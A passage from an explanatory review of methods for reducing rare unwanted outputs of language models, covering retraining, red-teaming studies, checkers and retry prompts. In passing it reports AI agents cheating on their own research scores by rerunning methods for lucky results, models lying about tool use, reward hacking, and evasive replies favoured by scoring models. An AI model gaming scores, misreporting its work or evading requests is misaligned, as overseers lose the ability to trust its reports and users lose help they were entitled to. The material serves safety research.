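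In October 2025, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, proposed a method called RePULSe that looks for those mistakes deliberately. It trains a second model to write the replies that the first model should avoid. If $p(s)$ is the first model's probability of writing reply $s$, and $r(s)$ is the reward model's score, the second model learns to produce replies with probabilities close to

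$$\sigma(s) \propto p(s)\,e^{-\beta r(s)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours low scores more strongly. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, good replies score 5, and one reply in 10,000 is bad and scores −5. The formula multiplies the odds of the bad reply by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it would make up roughly 69% of the second model's output. Because $p(s)$ is also in the formula, the search concentrates on bad replies that the first model might really write.

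Each training step then has two parts. One part is ordinary reinforcement learning on the first model's own replies, which keeps the average quality up. The other takes bad replies from the second model, weights them to correct for that model's imperfect match to $\sigma$, and makes the first model less likely to write them. The second model keeps learning as the first changes, so it can move on to the mistakes that remain.

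The researchers first tested RePULSe on a case small enough to calculate exactly. A very small model, DistilGPT2, continued the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and any continuation containing a word from a list of mostly swear words counted as bad. Ordinary methods reduced the chance of a bad continuation quickly at first, then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the chance kept falling and ended much lower, at almost the same average reward.

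They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe needs two sets of replies at each step, so to keep the comparison fair, they gave it half as many updates to the main model as the other methods. It still gave a better trade-off between average quality and the rate of bad replies, at least where that rate was already low. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with a suffix designed to provoke bad replies, although that test used only ten prompts.

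In these larger experiments, a reply counted as bad if the same reward model that had guided the training scored it below a threshold. A failure that the reward model doesn't detect would therefore be missing from both the training and the results. The researchers also expect the search to be harder when the model rarely fails, because the second model then has few bad replies to learn from. Failures are usually rare in released products, and RePULSe has not been tested on a model of that scale.

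### Automated researchers

Finding a good training method normally takes researchers a lot of time. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and the invention of unsupported claims, in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

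Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. It could then see the other agents' results and try again. The rules forbade training on the tests or on a stronger model's replies, and a monitoring program read the code before each run.

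The measure of success was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For example, a model that goes from 60% good replies to 90% has closed 75% of the gap, and its failure rate has fallen from 40% to 10%. Where the score is the share of good replies, closing 26% of the gap cuts failures by about a quarter, and closing 96% cuts them 25-fold.

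All ten failures also became less common on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures the humans addressed. The comparison favoured the agents, since they could try about 150 methods each time and keep the best, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but none of the winning methods came from cheating.

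In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

None of this directly shows that retraining removes rare failures. The researchers chose models with plenty of room for improvement, which scored below 90% on every test at the start. The tests had about 200 examples on average, so by the $3/n$ rule, even a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. That is higher than the 0.2% rate of lying about tools measured in ChatGPT's traffic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that some failures are too rare or too new to have a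 test, and their agents need a score to improve.

### What retraining costs

Retraining is slower than adding an instruction. One attempt on a small model can take only thirty minutes, but a company also has to find a method that works, train a much larger model and test the result before release. OpenAI needed a day just to put a finished model back into ChatGPT. About four months passed between its first investigation of the goblin habit and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 still had the habit when it was released.

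Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The Nerdy reward, for example, spread mentions of goblins to replies in other styles. According to MyJoyOnline, a study by the Oxford Internet Institute found that training models to be warmer could make them less accurate.

Anthropic's experiment had a similar side effect, although according to its summary the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. On a standard test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, because the test had only 200 prompts and the check rejected a method only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. But scores are unlikely to have fallen in all ten cases by chance. A model that follows instructions less well will also be harder to correct later through its system prompt.

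A developer who retrains a model needs to know the cause of the failure or have a reliable way to score it. OpenAI could trace the goblins to one reward because it could search for the word and compare replies with and without it. Flattery is harder to search for, and in the GPT-4o update it may have come from several changes that each looked harmless on their own.

RePULSe and Anthropic's agents can work even when the cause is unknown, because they train directly against a score. But if the cause remains, the next round of training may bring the failure back. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Removing the cause can have drawbacks too. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, but its investigation had found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter for every animal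 would have discarded many good examples.

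## Which works better, and do the two add up?

Few experiments directly compare adding an instruction, checking the replies, and doing both. The main one, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), measured how well models with different protections withstood people trying to make them produce unwanted replies.

### Anthropic's comparison in 2022

The researchers, at Anthropic, paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an assistant and try to get harmful replies from it. Each worker got a model at random, without knowing which. There were four versions, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

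- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt, so that it would behave like an assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model was the prompted model with a selection step. It wrote 16 replies, and a scoring model picked the two least harmful. (Workers always saw two replies and chose the more harmful one.)
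- The trained model had learned by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the same scoring model.

The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated the success of each from 0 to 4. They considered about 35% of the attacks successful, so these failures were common. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. The rejection-sampling model was the hardest to attack at every size, although the largest trained model matched it on the harmlessness score.

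That score came from the same scoring model that had selected the replies. It favours rejection sampling because bad replies that the model missed when selecting would also be missed when scoring. The workers' ratings don't have this problem, and rejection sampling also did best on them. But the ratings are subjective, and when other people reviewed a sample of the conversations, agreement about which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

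Ganguli and colleagues believe the rejection-sampling model did well partly by being evasive. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives the likely reason, which is that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and a scoring model trained on such choices will also give evasive replies higher scores. Both measures in the comparison count only harm, so a useless reply does as well as a careful and informative one.

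The experiment also can't fully separate the effects of the two remedies, because the rejection-sampling model drew its 16 replies from the prompted model, and no version applied selection to the plain model. The prompt made no visible difference on its own, so selection probably caused most of the improvement. But the prompt may have improved the replies available for selection.

DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a similar experiment with a chatbot called Sparrow. Combining reinforcement learning with choosing from eight replies gave the best results for both user preference and resistance to attack. Sparrow still did poorly on some rules, including those against insults and medical advice. The researchers had collected less training data for those rules, which suggests the scoring models had not learned to recognise violations.

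These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the 2022 prompts were example conversations given to models with little or no training in following a system prompt. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a system prompt about safety made all three models tested substantially safer against harmful requests split into fragments, though its effect on harmless requests varied.

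A ranking of defences may not carry over from one model to another. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with a defence called PriorityGoal accepted 7.5% of unsafe requests, the best result for that model. A Llama model with the same defence accepted 25.6%.

### A recent test on robot programs

No recent study appears to test both remedies on the same rare unwanted reply. The closest is *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), in which a small model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. For each of 252 programs that failed to lift or stack cubes, the model had up to five more attempts, with the scene reset before each one. Regenerating the program alone solved 68.3% of the cases. Adding a short, fixed set of task instructions to the retry prompt, such as to grasp the object at its centre, raised this to 86.1%.

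On 700 new scenes, using the guided prompt from the start raised the first-attempt success rate from 19.3% to 36.9%. The guided prompt also worded the request differently, which may explain some of the gain. After six attempts, the model had succeeded in 92.4% of scenes.

That is close to what independent attempts would give. If each attempt fails 63.1% of the time, all six fail with probability $0.631^6$, or 6.3%, which leaves a success rate of 93.7%. Without the instructions, all six would fail with probability $0.807^6$, or 27.6%. The instructions therefore cut the failure rate by only about a fifth for a single attempt, but by more than three quarters after six.

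This works because the simulator can tell reliably whether the robot has succeeded. A fallible checker would limit the benefit.

### When the two remedies multiply

If a model fails on 0.1% of replies, and a checker misses 10% of bad replies and rejects 2% of good ones, redrawing the rejected replies lowers the failure rate to 0.0102%, by the filtering formula given earlier. If an instruction halves the model's failure rate before checking, the effect on released replies depends on which failures it removes.

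Out of 100,000 first drafts, 100 are bad, and the checker catches 90 of them and misses 10:

| Effect of the instruction | Bad drafts | Missed by the checker | Failure rate of released replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 100 | 10 | 0.0102% |
| Removes half of every kind of failure | 50 | 5 | 0.0051% |
| Removes 50 failures that the checker would have caught | 50 | 10 | 0.0102% |
| Removes only the 10 that the checker would have missed | 90 | 0 | 0% |

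If the instruction reduces all kinds of failure by the same proportion, the effects of the two remedies multiply. If it removes only failures that the checker would have caught anyway, it adds no protection. An instruction that lowers the model's failure rate by just a tenth could remove every bad reply that now reaches users, if that tenth includes all the failures the checker misses. A developer who tests instructions without the checker could therefore reject the most useful one.

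The last two rows assume that the checker always catches some kinds of failure and always misses others. If it instead missed one bad reply in ten at random, the effects of the two remedies would always multiply. Real checkers are somewhere between these two cases.

An instruction and a checker with the same target probably prevent many of the same bad replies. A filter for the word "goblin" and an instruction not to write "goblin" mostly affect the same replies, and neither does much to prevent "small green cave-dweller". It is better to collect bad replies that the checker missed and write the instruction for those.

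When an instruction does affect caught and missed failures alike, the remedies multiply exactly if one uses odds instead of rates. For a prompt where the instruction divides the odds of failure by $e^{\delta}$, and the system redraws until the checker approves,

$$\text{odds after both} = \text{odds before} \times e^{-\delta} \times \frac{m}{1-f}$$

where $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. This matters most for clustered failures. Suppose a prompt fails 99% of the time. Checking alone leaves a failure rate of 91%, and an instruction that divides the odds by 100 leaves 50%. Together they bring it down to 9%, because the instruction makes good replies common enough for the checker to find one.

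### When an instruction hides the failures that remain

An instruction can also increase the number of bad replies released. Suppose it halves the number of bad drafts from 100 to 50, but the remaining ones are harder to spot, so the checker misses 30% of them instead of 10%. It then releases 15 bad replies instead of 10, and the failure rate rises from 0.0102% to 0.0153%.

In general, if the instruction cuts failures to a fraction $k$ of their former number and the miss rate goes from $m$ to $m'$, the released failures change by a factor of about

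$$\frac{k\,m'}{m}$$

An instruction that halves the failures does net harm if the miss rate more than doubles.

This could happen with invented search results. A model told not to make false claims about its searches might stop writing "my search found" but still state the invented fact. A checker that compares claimed searches with the record of real ones would catch the false claim of a search, but not the invented fact on its own.

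How often instructions have this effect is unknown, but miss rates can change that much, as they did between the short puzzles and the large tasks in ImpossibleBench. A developer can detect the problem by measuring the miss rate again on bad replies that the model wrote with the instruction in its prompt.

The opposite mistake is to blame an instruction for failures that were already there. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) asked nine models for data in a strict format. The most common failure was wrapping the data in markers meant for displaying code. Removing the markers made only 48.0% of the 681 replies that failed this way valid, and most of the others contained text that was too long. When a change to the prompt suppressed the markers, failures seemed to shift towards excessive length. The new prompt may only have revealed the length failures, because the software's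 error message for a wrapped reply doesn't show whether it is also too long.

### Retrying with a different prompt

Regenerating a reply from the same prompt rarely helps if that prompt nearly always fails, but a system can change the probabilities by adding text to the prompt before retrying, such as an instruction or a description of the problem the checker found.

Consider again the clustered case, in which 1,000 prompts in a million always fail and the system allows one retry. Suppose an instruction lowers the failure rate on those 1,000 prompts to 10%. With the same checker as before, the results per million requests are:

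| Prompt | Bad replies released | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt for both attempts | 190 | 1,210 |
| Instruction added only for the retry | 109 | 497 |
| Instruction in both attempts | 11 | 411 |

Adding the instruction only for the retry prevents most of the extra bad replies and more than half of the refusals. But it doesn't affect the 100 bad first drafts that the checker approves, so including it from the start is much safer.

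Adding the instruction only after a rejection keeps it out of most conversations, which reduces needless refusals. If the instruction makes the model refuse one harmless request in 1,000, using it from the start causes about 1,000 needless refusals per million requests, compared with about 20 if it is added only after a rejection. If we also count the refusals in the table, using it from the start is worthwhile when a bad reply is more than about nine times as harmful as a refusal.

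In the robot experiment, the model had succeeded in 92.4% of scenes after six attempts with guidance from the start, and in 90.1% with the same guidance added after the first failure, so the timing made little difference to the final result. The simulator never approved a failed first attempt, but a fallible checker would approve some.

#### What to put in the retry prompt

Showing the model its rejected reply and asking for a better one often works less well than simply drawing a new reply from the original prompt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026) compared ways of retrying programming tasks with small models. The smallest Qwen model solved 74.9% of the tasks within eight plain redraws. It solved 68.8% when it was also shown its failed program, and adding the test results made no difference. The larger 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way.

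Showing the models their failed program probably hurt the retries because the models copied it. When they saw it, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% of plain redraws. Showing them programs written for other tasks did not do this harm, so the longer prompt was not the problem.

Newer and larger models can have the same weakness. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave Qwen3.6-27B four attempts at each of 167 difficult mathematical proofs:

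| Added to the retry prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only a request for a correct, complete proof | 45 |
| Failed proof | 18 |
| Failed proof and the checker's error message | 40 |
| Error message without the failed proof | 41 |

Showing the failed proof made results worse. Adding the error message undid most of that effect, but no version clearly did better than the plain request. Without the failed proof, an error message from a different problem worked about as well as the right one.

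Aphale and Singh got a similar result with robot programs. Feedback chosen for the actual failure solved 85.3% of cases, while feedback from other kinds of failure on the same task solved 86.1%, so the gain seems to have come from general advice about the task. On a task that required the robot to grasp a nut by its rim, the success rate fell from 97.5% to 82.5% with the bad advice to grasp objects at the centre.

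A specific complaint should help more when it contains something the model can act on. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested agents whose actions had to satisfy fixed rules, such as getting a user's confirmation first. Without an explanation, the agents often repeated the forbidden action, and the smallest model tried each one about 1.9 times on average. Because the rules are fixed, repeating the action cannot succeed until the missing requirement is met, much like redrawing on a prompt that always fails. When the system explained each refusal, agents corrected 9.1% of denied actions, a small gain over the 5.5% they corrected without explanations.

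These experiments concern programs, proofs and rule-bound actions, where an exact test determines success. If the checker can make mistakes, its feedback could lead the model to pass the check without fixing the fault. For example, a model told that its reply contains a banned word may remove the word but keep the harmful advice.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that, for harmful replies, blocking was the most reliable response to a checker's warning. In one test, where the checker read the model's internal activations instead of its text, blocking cut the success rate of jailbreaks on a 14-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 4.2%, with only a small increase in needless refusals. Regenerating with a correction also worked very well, but mainly on larger models.

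### Matching the remedy to the failure

Which remedy to use depends on whether a checker can recognise the failure, whether regenerating the reply usually fixes it, whether the developer knows about it in advance, and whether anyone can undo the harm. If a failure fits more than one row of this table and its harm is irreversible, the row for irreversible harm takes priority.

| Kind of failure | Remedy | Evidence |
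|---|---|---|
| A checker can recognise it, and failures are spread over prompts | Check each reply and redraw | Fairly strong for narrow tasks. The classifier built by Ziegler and colleagues missed about 0.1% of injuries in ordinary stories |
| A checker can recognise it, but the same prompts keep failing | Block the reply, or retry once with a changed prompt that leaves out the rejected reply | Guan and colleagues support blocking. The gains from changed prompts come from robot programs and rule-bound agents |
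| The developer knows about it, but no checker can recognise it | Add an instruction that gives the model an acceptable alternative, and have people count the failures that remain | Mixed. In ImpossibleBench, strict wording worked well on short puzzles but much less well on large tasks |
| Nobody knows about it yet, but a checker could recognise it | Search real or simulated traffic for it, then add a filter or an instruction | One retrospective test, in which OpenAI's audit would have found calculator hacking before release |
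| Nobody knows about it, and no checker could recognise it | Consensus sampling, if the failure is rare in enough of the models and users can accept frequent abstentions | A mathematical proof and two small experiments |
| An agent makes a mistake that it can undo | Check at intervals and go back to the last good step | Strong in theory, but the test by Zhao and colleagues used only arithmetic |
| The action is irreversible | Check before the action, and ask the user if the checker rejects it | The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic's full system missed 17% of 52 real cases |
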